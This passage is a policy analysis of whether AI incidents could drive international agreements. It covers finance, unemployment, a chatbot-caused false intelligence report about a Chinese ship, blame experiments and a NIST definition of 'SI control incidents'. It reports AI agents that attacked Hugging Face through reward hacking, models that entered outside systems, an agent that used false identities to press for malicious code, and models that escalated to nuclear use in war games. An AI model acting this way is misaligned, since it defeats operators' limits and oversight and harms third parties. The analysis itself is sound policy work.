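The history is more encouraging if the aim is to change what companies do. Basel III made banks raise a great deal of capital, whereas the binding nuclear conventions of 1986 did not regulate how reactors were run. Access to markets partly explains the difference. In 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint capital standard and threatened to apply it to foreign banks on their territory. This gave Japan and others a strong interest in a common standard, which became the Basel agreement of 1988. A group of large economies could apply similar pressure by letting their banks buy only AI models that had passed an agreed test.

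Banking rules had two advantages that a limit on frontier AI would lack. Supervisors can inspect a bank's accounts, and a government that lets its banks run short of capital endangers its own economy first. But a government that secretly allowed a forbidden training run might expect to gain from it. A treaty would not make the run easier to detect, though it could create a right to inspect and make withdrawal slower and more public. Legal form probably matters little for rules that governments already want their firms to follow, such as limits on automated trading, but it matters more where each side fears that the other will quietly change its mind.

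Financial officials could also push for international cooperation on AI beyond finance. On 26 November 2026, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, called for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing new AI models before and after their release, Milliken and Seers reported. He cannot negotiate an arms control treaty, but a crash would give people in his position a reason to ask for information about AI models that they do not receive now.

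### Job losses have no date

Mass unemployment would affect many more people than a brief crash, but it would be harder to recognise as an incident. American employers lay off roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. If AI eliminated two million American jobs in a year, that would add about 170,000 layoffs a month, or a tenth of the usual number. At that rate, AI would have eliminated ten million jobs after five years, yet no single month would have looked like a disaster.

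Researchers disagree about whether AI-driven job losses have begun. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25. They found that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed workers, after adjusting for shocks that hit whole firms. They read this as an early sign that AI is replacing entry-level workers.

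Other studies suggest less disruption. Yale University's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than it had during earlier waves of technology. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours. The results can all be true, because a sharp fall in hiring for one age group may barely change a national average. AI's effects are also hard to separate from other causes. American interest rates began to rise the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

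By late 2026, about two-thirds of executive teams at major American companies had discussed AI in their latest earnings calls, but most gave no specific evidence that it had made their companies more productive, according to Goldman Sachs analysts cited by ANI. This weakens the case that AI has already replaced many workers, though a company can stop hiring beginners because it expects AI to raise productivity later.

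Governments can respond to unemployment through domestic policy, whatever its cause. They can extend benefits, pay for retraining, subsidise wages or tax the companies that profit. They don't need a rival state's consent for any of this, and people who lose their jobs usually demand help from their own government first.

### Could unemployment make leaders want a deal?

Unemployment might still lead to an agreement by changing who holds power and what voters will accept. As a small example, many local ballots in the November 2026 elections included measures to restrict data centres, according to The Standard. A government under much greater pressure might restrict AI at home, and its companies would then complain that foreign competitors faced no such limits. The government would then have reason to seek the same limits abroad. China's leaders have their own reasons to fear unemployment.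 When the official rate for young people in Chinese cities reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, the government stopped publishing it for several months.

States have made binding agreements about work for reasons like these. The victors of the First World War created the International Labour Organization in the peace treaty of 1919, amid strikes and fear of revolution. Its constitution says that a country that treats its workers badly makes it harder for others to treat theirs well. However, the victors were already remaking much of the international order.

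Unemployment has at least as often turned governments against one another. In 1933, with about a quarter of American workers unemployed, delegates from 66 countries met in London to revive the world economy. The conference collapsed after President Roosevelt refused to stabilise the dollar. The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated at least two million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. These losses changed American politics and led to tariffs on Chinese goods from 2018. If workers lost their jobs to a foreign company's AI, politicians could easily blame foreigners again.

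An agreement about money would be more likely than one about training AI. A government that taxed AI companies to support the unemployed would need other countries' help to stop the companies from moving their profits abroad. In 2021 more than 130 countries accepted a plan for taxing multinational companies. One part, a minimum tax of 15 per cent, depended on each country passing its own law, and dozens have done so. The other part, which would let countries tax more of the profits that foreign companies earn from their residents, required a new treaty. Negotiators published a draft in 2023, but governments have never opened it for signature.

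## Could a military accident involving AI push rival powers to agree?

Rival armed forces have sometimes signed binding agreements after dangerous encounters, whereas finance officials usually respond to a shock with voluntary standards. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such agreements in 1972 and 1989 because both feared that one captain's or pilot's mistake could start a war neither wanted. AI gives armed forces new ways to make such mistakes, and American forces reportedly came close to a serious one in the spring of 2026.

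### The Chinese ship

On 18 September, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), about an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

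Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays CNN's explanation of the error. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified what was on board. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which looked as trustworthy as any other. Officials examined the evidence more closely only shortly before the operation was due to start. They found the mistake and called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

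CNN's account rests on four unnamed sources. All four said the military had moved to intercept the ship, but only two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said aircraft were already in the air, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網's *AI誤判中國船載核武計畫零件！美軍一度要攔截*. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters that had supplied the intelligence on the manifest, did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, offered no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

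One source told CNN that the false report "almost started a war". That is a guess about how China would have reacted, and an earlier case gives some reason to treat it cautiously. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious and the United States refused to apologise, but neither side fired a shot. An armed American raid on a Chinese ship during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed search in port, but it is unclear how much more.

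The *Yinhe* affair also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without AI. Some Chinese internet users made a similar point about the 2026 episode, according to *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), a social media post by the Chinese state newspaper 環球时报. They accused the US military of blaming AI for its own failures and recalled the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

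No official Chinese response is known. China's defence ministry held its monthly press conference six days after CNN's report, but a summary for the state news agency Xinhua, *国防部新闻发言人就近期涉军问题答记者问* (王, 2026), does not mention the ship. When reporters asked about military relations with Washington, ministry spokesman Jiang Bin called for more dialogue and careful management of differences (經濟通, *【習特會】中國國防部：願與美方共同努力*).

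Chinese scholars were more direct. In Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Shen Yi of Fudan University said the episode made cooperation on AI safety a practical necessity for managing crises. He added that neither country would have to share military models or sensitive data, because the priority was to stop technical failures from growing into security crises. Global Times is a state newspaper, so the government probably doesn't strongly object to his view, but the view isn't a government position.

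### How AI could start a fight that nobody ordered

The most obvious danger is false identification. A chatbot can produce a confident, well-written answer from weak evidence, and in the ship's case the formatting removed the usual signs of a hasty judgement. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before. 聯合新聞網 reported that some older intelligence officers felt AI put analysts under pressure to work faster, and that younger analysts were more likely to trust it uncritically. The technology is also very widely used. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million American defence personnel had used one system, GenAI.mil, within five months. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification in the strikes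 on Iran.

Faster planning makes false identification harder to catch because it usually leaves less time for second thoughts. According to Fortune (2026), up to six months could pass between collecting intelligence and carrying out a bombing mission during the Second World War and the Vietnam War, and AI has shortened this considerably.

The errors could add up quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose analysts write 1,000 reports a month, 1 per cent of them are false, and reviewers catch 95 per cent of the false ones. On average, one false report gets through every two months. If AI lets the analysts write 4,000 reports of the same quality, reviewers have a quarter of the time for each one. If they then catch only 80 per cent of the false reports, eight get through every month, 16 times as many as before, even though the reports are no less accurate.

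Automated systems could also provoke one another. For example, two rivals might send uncrewed boats to patrol the same strait. One side's boats might be programmed to switch on their targeting radar whenever a foreign boat comes within five kilometres, and the other side's boats to treat targeting radar as the start of an attack and open fire. Each rule may seem sensible to the engineers who wrote it, but together they would turn a routine approach into a battle within seconds. The flash crash of 2010 involved a similar loop between trading programs. The exchange could break that loop by suspending trading for five seconds, but nobody has the authority to pause two hostile fleets.

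After a clash, each government would have to decide whether the other's leaders had ordered it. The cause could instead be a reckless pilot or, now, a software fault. But a government that had deliberately tested its rival's defences would have reason to claim that its drone had malfunctioned, so even a true claim of malfunction might not be believed. Fabricated evidence could make the cause harder still to establish. Defense One (2026) reports that one special operations leader worries AI fakes will raise doubts about what is true and make it harder for the United States to unite against an attack.

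### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gives some idea of how language models behave in a crisis. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model sent its opponent a signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered.

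For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams of players. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them significantly.

Both studies are weak evidence about real wars. A model that uses a nuclear weapon in a game kills nobody, and it may be repeating a pattern from fiction and strategy games. The models in the older study are also much less capable than those that armed forces can use now. More importantly, no government is known to let a language model decide whether to fight. In the ship's case, a chatbot supplied a false fact, and people made every decision that followed. A more relevant experiment would give some officers a false report from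 an AI system and others the same report from a human analyst, under the same time pressure, and compare how many in each group approved the operation.

### The agreements of 1972 and 1989

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely around the world, and their crews sometimes tried to frighten one another. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

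The agreement is binding and practical. It forbids crews to simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Crews may not launch objects towards a ship or shine searchlights at its bridge, and pilots may not drop objects near ships or perform aerobatics over them. Ships watching the other side's ships must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Each country must give several days' warning of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval officers meet every year to review complaints. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships.

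These rules did not prevent every incident. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters Moscow claimed in the Black Sea. But the annual meetings continued even when relations were bad, including in the years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which the two countries signed in June 1989, extended the same approach to land and air. One of the events that led to it was a Soviet sentry's fatal shooting of an American officer, Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany in 1985. The agreement covers troops who stray across a border, areas of high tension where both forces are operating, and dangerous interference with command networks. It also covers lasers, which were then a fairly new military technology. It lets armed forces keep and improve their lasers but forbids using them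 in ways that could injure the other side's personnel or damage its equipment. A similar agreement on AI could forbid certain uses near a rival's forces while leaving each country free to build whatever systems it liked.

### Why the 2001 collision had a different result

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the death and for landing without permission. Each government blamed the other's pilot.

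The two countries had already agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks about safety at sea, and their officials met under that agreement after the collision. But they did not agree on detailed rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft until November 2014, and those rules are voluntary. An annex on encounters in the air, which might have helped in 2001, followed ten months later.

The most important difference from 1972 was probably that the danger in 2001 was one-sided. American and Soviet forces had followed each other, so crews on both sides needed protection. China, however, was not flying surveillance planes along the American coast. It wanted the American flights to stop, and rules for intercepting them safely would have implied that they could continue.

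Anger made compromise harder in 2001. Chinese media treated the dead pilot as a hero, while American television followed the crew's detention day by day. The collisions of 1967 had killed nobody, and naval officers worked out the agreement largely out of public view. Timing also mattered, because the Soviet and American leaders wanted agreements to sign at their Moscow summit in 1972, whereas the new Bush administration saw China as a competitor when it took office.

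However, deaths and anger do not always prevent a binding agreement. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet Union insisted that the plane had been spying, but within nine months the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted a treaty amendment requiring states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The victims came from many countries, a specialised organisation already existed, and the amendment protected airliners that every government wanted to keep flying. The amendment restricted no military technology, and it took 14 years to collect enough ratifications to enter into force.

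### What the United States and China have agreed so far

On 16 November 2024, in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of checking compliance, and it covered only one decision, though the most important one. Neither country had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, so both probably gave up little by making the promise.

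The understanding that Bessent described on 20 November 2026 is wider but less precise. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said in the interview that both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first statement covers every military decision that AI makes, while the second covers only the launch of a major operation. Without a written text, nobody outside the talks can tell which version the leaders accepted, or whether they accepted the same one.

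Neither version would have prevented the planned boarding of the Chinese ship. Humans were involved at every stage, since an analyst put the question to the chatbot, commanders prepared the operation, and a boarding team was getting ready to carry it out. But they had no reliable way to check what the AI had told them. One of CNN's sources complained that there was "no real guidance" on how keeping a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Different parts of the US government also use different AI systems, with no single standard for checking their output.

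Talks on crisis communication address the problem more directly. American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the first session of a working group on preventing and handling crises, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. China's foreign ministry had announced on 26 September that the two countries would accelerate work on a memorandum on the subject. The announcement came eight days after CNN's report, but the word "accelerate" suggests that the work had already begun, and the two defence ministers had agreed in October 2025 to set up military channels. Neither government has publicly linked the talks to the ship.

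A memorandum would help only if both sides used it. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon. The two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023, but little contact followed. Even a call would not settle every dispute. If American officers had telephoned Beijing about the ship, China could have denied that it was carrying nuclear components, but Washington might not have believed the denial, just as it did not believe China's denials about the *Yinhe*.

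In September 2026, an expert group in Geneva produced a non-binding text on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Earlier drafts would have banned those that cannot be used lawfully and required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest. States responded in November by giving themselves two more years. Even a binding version of such a text would not have covered the ship incident, because a chatbot that helps an analyst write reports is not a weapon.

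### Would fear of accidental war be enough?

Fear of accidental war is a strong reason to expect some kind of agreement. A war between nuclear powers would be a disaster for both, whichever side's system had failed. Rules to prevent one also require little sacrifice. In the two-state model, a country that promises not to simulate attacks gives up almost none of the benefit of winning the AI race, so it has little temptation to cheat. The armed forces have their own interest in such rules, because their people would die first.

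The ship episode suggests how secrecy could hinder an agreement. It remained hidden for months, and the Chinese crew may never have known how close armed Americans came to boarding their ship. In 1967, by contrast, sailors on both sides saw the collisions and could photograph them. To convince China that a chatbot had caused the error, American officials might have to reveal which signals they had intercepted, which they would be reluctant to do even if they wanted an agreement. Unless a government admits what happened, an accident like this can alarm experts and journalists, but diplomats have no agreed facts to discuss.

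A pledge of human control is also much harder to check than the 1972 rules. A captain who sees a gun pointed at his ship cannot tell whether a person approved the order to aim it.

| Agreement | Binding? | Main subject | Could the other side see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes | Dangerous behaviour by ships and aircraft | Usually |
| Dangerous Military Activities, 1989 | Yes | Border crossings, lasers, interference with command networks | Often |
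| US-China rules for encounters, 2014 | No | Safe behaviour by ships and aircraft | Usually |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | No | Human control over nuclear use | No |
| Trump-Xi understanding, 2026 | No | Human involvement in military decisions | No |

An AI agreement modelled on the 1972 agreement would therefore work better if it regulated what forces do rather than how they decide. It could require uncrewed ships to carry markings and keep a minimum distance from crewed ones, and ban each side's automated systems from aiming targeting radar at the other's forces in peacetime. It might also require each government to contact the other before boarding one of the other's merchant ships. This rule would have applied to the Chinese ship whether the false report came from a chatbot or a human analyst. In peacetime, international law already generally requires the consent of the state where a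 ship is registered before another state can board it. But countries at war claim wider rights to search neutral ships, and the United States would probably be unwilling to give these up.

The Pentagon is also moving towards faster use of AI. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced its AI strategy in January 2026, he promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", which could easily include the sort of review that saved the Chinese ship. The Pentagon is partly trying to avoid falling behind China, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. Officers who believe the faster side will win may accept rules about distance and radar but reject any that slow their decisions.

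A military accident is more likely to produce rules for using AI than limits on developing it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement did not shrink either navy. The day after signing it, the two governments agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on missiles, but those limits came from two and a half years of separate talks. The talks began because both countries worried about the cost and danger of the arms race, and they had little to do with collisions between warships.

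## When is the AI system blamed rather than the people behind it?

Whether a government blames an AI incident on a person or on the technology affects how it is likely to respond. If it blames a careless engineer or a criminal user, it can prosecute them, and a company can dismiss its employee. But punishing one person doesn't fix a fault in the technology, just as dismissing a ship's captain after a collision caused by faulty steering software does nothing about other ships that run the same software. A government that blames the technology therefore has a reason to write rules for everyone who builds it, and to talk to other governments if their companies build it too.

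Blame does not simply follow from proof of what caused the harm, so researchers have tested experimentally where people put it.

### What experiments have found

The best-known experiments concern cars that a person and a computer drive together. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) had Americans read about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. In most versions, one driver, human or machine, controlled the car, and a second was supposed to correct the first one's mistakes. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

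When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, and it hardly mattered whether it was a person or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. In the first study, with 786 participants, the human driver's average blame score in that case was between 73 and 78 and the machine's was between 53 and 57, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018). A machine that shared the car with another machine scored about 68 for the same mistake, so sharing the car with a human seems to have reduced the blame the machine received.

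The direction of this effect is better established than its size. The gap was about 17 points in the first study and 11 in a later one that presented the crash as a newspaper article. It shrank to 2.6 points when Awad and Levine repeated the newspaper version with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. They still worry that the public will under-react to faults in automated cars and that juries will be too lenient on manufacturers, but a 2.6-point gap is weak evidence for either concern.

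Those cars could only steer or fail to steer, but an AI agent can choose a method that nobody suggested, and people judge it differently when it does. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. A follow-up with about 160 people varied how much the user had decided.

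| What the user decided | Blame on the AI | Blame on the user |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The goal only | 74 | 50 |
| Neither | 73 | 49 |

People blamed an AI that chose only the method as much as one that also chose the goal. So a system can be seen as the culprit without choosing its own goal, as long as nobody told it to break the law. The July attack on Hugging Face is closest to the middle row, since OpenAI set the tasks and its agents decided to attack another company. The match is imperfect because OpenAI had asked for a kind of hacking, whereas the user in the story had asked for nothing improper.

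When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. Adding the developer lowered their causal ratings of the user, but not of the AI. People can evidently hold a machine and its maker responsible at the same time, at least when they rate each on a separate scale.

Courts often have to divide a fixed amount of fault, and an AI system cannot receive a share. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors two accidents each from a set of four, which included a fake kidnapping call made with a cloned voice. The jurors split the fault between the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36 per cent of them gave the AI some. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked for a new split. In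 between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some of its share moved to the user or the victim.

Most of these jurors never blamed the AI, which seems to contradict Carro and Lagnado. But they had just received some training in legal fault, and their cases were accidents in which ordinary people had also been careless.

All the participants lived in the United States or Britain, and they read short stories in which the facts were settled. A treaty would need the consent of Chinese officials, who would hear several competing accounts of an incident and might trust none of them. The experiments also measured blame, not support for new rules, so any link between the two remains an assumption.

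### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and its maker. A car's crumple zone does the opposite, collapsing in a crash to protect the people inside. The person blamed is usually the nearest operator, who may have had little real control. At Three Mile Island, one of Elish's examples, early accounts stressed errors by the operators, who had received misleading information in the control room.

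On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and cut the number of employees in each car from two to one.

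The criminal case followed Elish's pattern closely. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone, was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Awad and Levine noted that the press also focused on her distraction.

The safety investigation fits less well, because the board named her inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight. Only an individual went to court, but Uber stopped its road tests for months, closed its Arizona operation and sold its self-driving business in 2020. The crash did not promptly produce a rule for the whole industry. American regulators first required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems in 2021.

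### What shifts the blame

People blame the system more when no human instructed it to act, as Carro and Lagnado's results show. They also blame it more when no one was obviously negligent, because there is no careless person to blame instead. Unexplained behaviour has a similar effect, since a company that doesn't know why its model did something can hardly promise that it won't happen again. OpenAI could largely explain the July attack as reward hacking, which made the problem look more fixable.

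Serious incidents at several developers may be the most persuasive sign that the technology itself is at fault. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is. Suppose also that each developer has a 90 per cent chance of a serious incident within a year if the technology is at fault, and a 30 per cent chance if carelessness is the only cause. A single incident should then raise the official's estimate from 10 to 25 per cent. If there are four developers and all of them have incidents, the estimate should rise to 90 per cent.

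These invented numbers are based on the assumption that the developers' mistakes are independent. Staff at both Anthropic and Meta gave agents internet access by accident, which suggests that companies share bad habits as well as training methods. If all four developers had made the same mistake for the same reason, the official would learn little more from their four incidents than from one.

The number of incidents is uncertain. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed about 30 cases of agents acting without authorisation between July and October. His own count was above 80. His firm sells protection against such problems, but even the lower figure makes it hard to blame all the incidents on one incompetent team.

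Blame shifts back towards people when a test is misconfigured, a safeguard is missing or a user is malicious. The first row of Carro and Lagnado's results suggests that a malicious user shifts it most. The main episodes of 2026 had no malicious user, but each involved human error or risky human choices.

| Episode | Reasons to blame the system | Reasons to blame people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Nobody told them to attack it, and hundreds joined in | OpenAI had reduced safeguards and missed early signs |
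| Anthropic's models enter outside systems | The models went beyond their tests | The test machines had internet access by mistake |
| British government tests in July | An agent tried to plant malicious code in a real project | The testers allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards |

According to TechRadar, Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and faults in its harness, the software through which a model acts. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. On this account, the models seem to have acted on false information rather than rebelled.

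The British case is harder to dismiss as a blunder. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept its malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The testers had chosen the risky conditions to see what the agents could do, and they disclosed this themselves. A critic could still say the institute should have isolated its tests better, and it has since added more layers of isolation and monitoring.

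### One attack, three descriptions

Hugging Face first announced the July attack as an intrusion, five days before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. Seen as a security lapse, the attack called for repairing servers and searching for the intruder. By 2 August, Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) described it as the work of "rogue" models acting autonomously, which puts the blame on the AI system. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, treated it as a company's failure. The same article reported that he did not plan to sue but wanted a way to hold companies accountable when their mistakes lead to such attacks.

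All three descriptions are accurate, and OpenAI's own report supports each. But they lead to different remedies, and only the system-failure description would make the attack a no-fault incident. A rival may also reject such a description, as some Chinese internet users did when they accused the US military of using AI as an excuse in the case of the Chinese ship.

No known poll since July has asked people whether they blame the agents, the companies or both, so it is unclear which description the public prefers. A question that made people choose between "the AI" and "the company" would hide the many who blame both. Asking about each separately would avoid that problem but would not show whom people wanted to pay for the damage.

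### An official name for uninstructed action

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies gave the system-failure description an official name, "SI control incident". The agencies were NIST, which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, which works to protect the country's computer networks. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define it as an incident in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep it under human oversight. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the term uses "SI" because an executive order requires agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

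"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that the agent reads, and models deliberately built to misbehave on cue. The AI system is the source of a control incident, unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system. An agent could also cause a control incident without hacking, for example by moving money or contacting outsiders without permission.

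The definition does not require the operator to be blameless. One of the agencies' examples is an agent that exploits a weakness introduced by human error. Anthropic's misconfigured tests could therefore count as control incidents even if Anthropic was at fault. The definition separates who gave the order from who was careless, which public arguments about "rogue AI" tend to confuse.

With such a category, officials can count the cases and look for patterns. Otherwise, an agency might file the July attack with ordinary break-ins by human hackers, and nobody would notice that different companies' agents kept exceeding their instructions in similar ways. The agencies also advise developers to preserve the model and records of its reasoning and blocked actions, which would help investigators establish the cause. American and Chinese officials have published no definition of an incident for their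 new channel, and could borrow this one or debate it.

The category is still narrow. The practices are voluntary, and CISA said they were aimed particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering wider guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Developers would usually make the first judgement about their own agents, and they might need weeks to rule out a hidden attacker. The July attack is also hard to classify, because many agents joined it after reading other agents' messages. Those messages didn't come from the operator or from an adversary in the usual sense, so the actions were probably uninstructed, but the agencies' wording is unclear enough that this could be disputed.

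### Does blaming the machine excuse the company?

Critics can reply that all this gives companies an excuse. An AI system cannot pay compensation or go to prison. People may rationalise harm by saying that "the system decided", according to *Rethinking personhood and agency*, an article on how AI affects ideas of responsibility. The mock jurors' responses lend this objection some support, because when jurors blamed the AI less, they did not reliably put more blame on the company that had deployed it.

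The liability rule can greatly change how much a company pays. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a jury finds the victim 1 per cent at fault, the company 1 per cent and a penniless user 98 per cent. If each defendant owes only its own share, the victim can collect $1,000 from the company. Under joint and several liability, any defendant at fault can be made to pay everything the victim is owed, so the company would have to pay $99,000. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying that rule to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

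However, companies don't always gain by blaming the AI system. It may help in a lawsuit, where an unpredictable system can sound like bad luck. But when a government is considering limits on the technology, a company does better to admit to one misconfigured test and promise to fix it, because a fine or a dismissal would hurt it much less than being refused a licence. Rules on the technology would also bind the companies that build it, so a government can adopt them and still penalise a negligent company.

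Chernobyl shows that states can act on a technology while blaming its operators. In Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts said the accident happened mainly because staff had broken the rules. The two nuclear conventions followed in September, and in 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years each. The IAEA's safety advisers did not put more of the blame on the reactor's design until 1992. The chance that any country's operators might make a mistake was reason enough for states to accept a duty to report accidents. To accept a limit on training AI, governments would also have to believe that careful people using the same methods could fail.

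## Does it matter which country's AI caused the harm?

Governments may agree that an AI system, rather than a careless person, caused an incident and still disagree about which country to blame. In October 2026, hackers tampered with refrigerators at around 700 French shops, spoiling food worth millions of euros. France blamed an Iranian military unit, and Iran denied it, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, claimed that the hackers had used a Chinese AI model and called this "probably the worst of all worlds" (The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*).

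The user's country and the developer's country were also different in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign of 2025 in which hackers used an American model.

| Incident | Who built the AI | Who used it | Who suffered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | An American company | Chinese state-sponsored hackers, according to that company | A handful of about 30 targets |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | An American company | The same company, in a test | Hugging Face |
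| French refrigerators, October 2026 | A Chinese developer, according to Bessent | An Iranian military unit, according to France | Shops and a blood bank |

When an AI system's developer and user come from different countries, a government can choose which country to blame, and it will usually prefer a rival.

### How blame could speed up the race

If a Chinese company's AI agents shut down an American port, officials in Washington might conclude that Chinese laboratories are reckless and cut off their supply of advanced chips. Beijing would probably see this as an attempt to hold China back and respond by spending more on its own chips and models. Washington would then have less influence over Chinese developers and more reason to fear them. In the two-state model, governments that blamed only each other's systems wanted a treaty more than before but were just as tempted to race.

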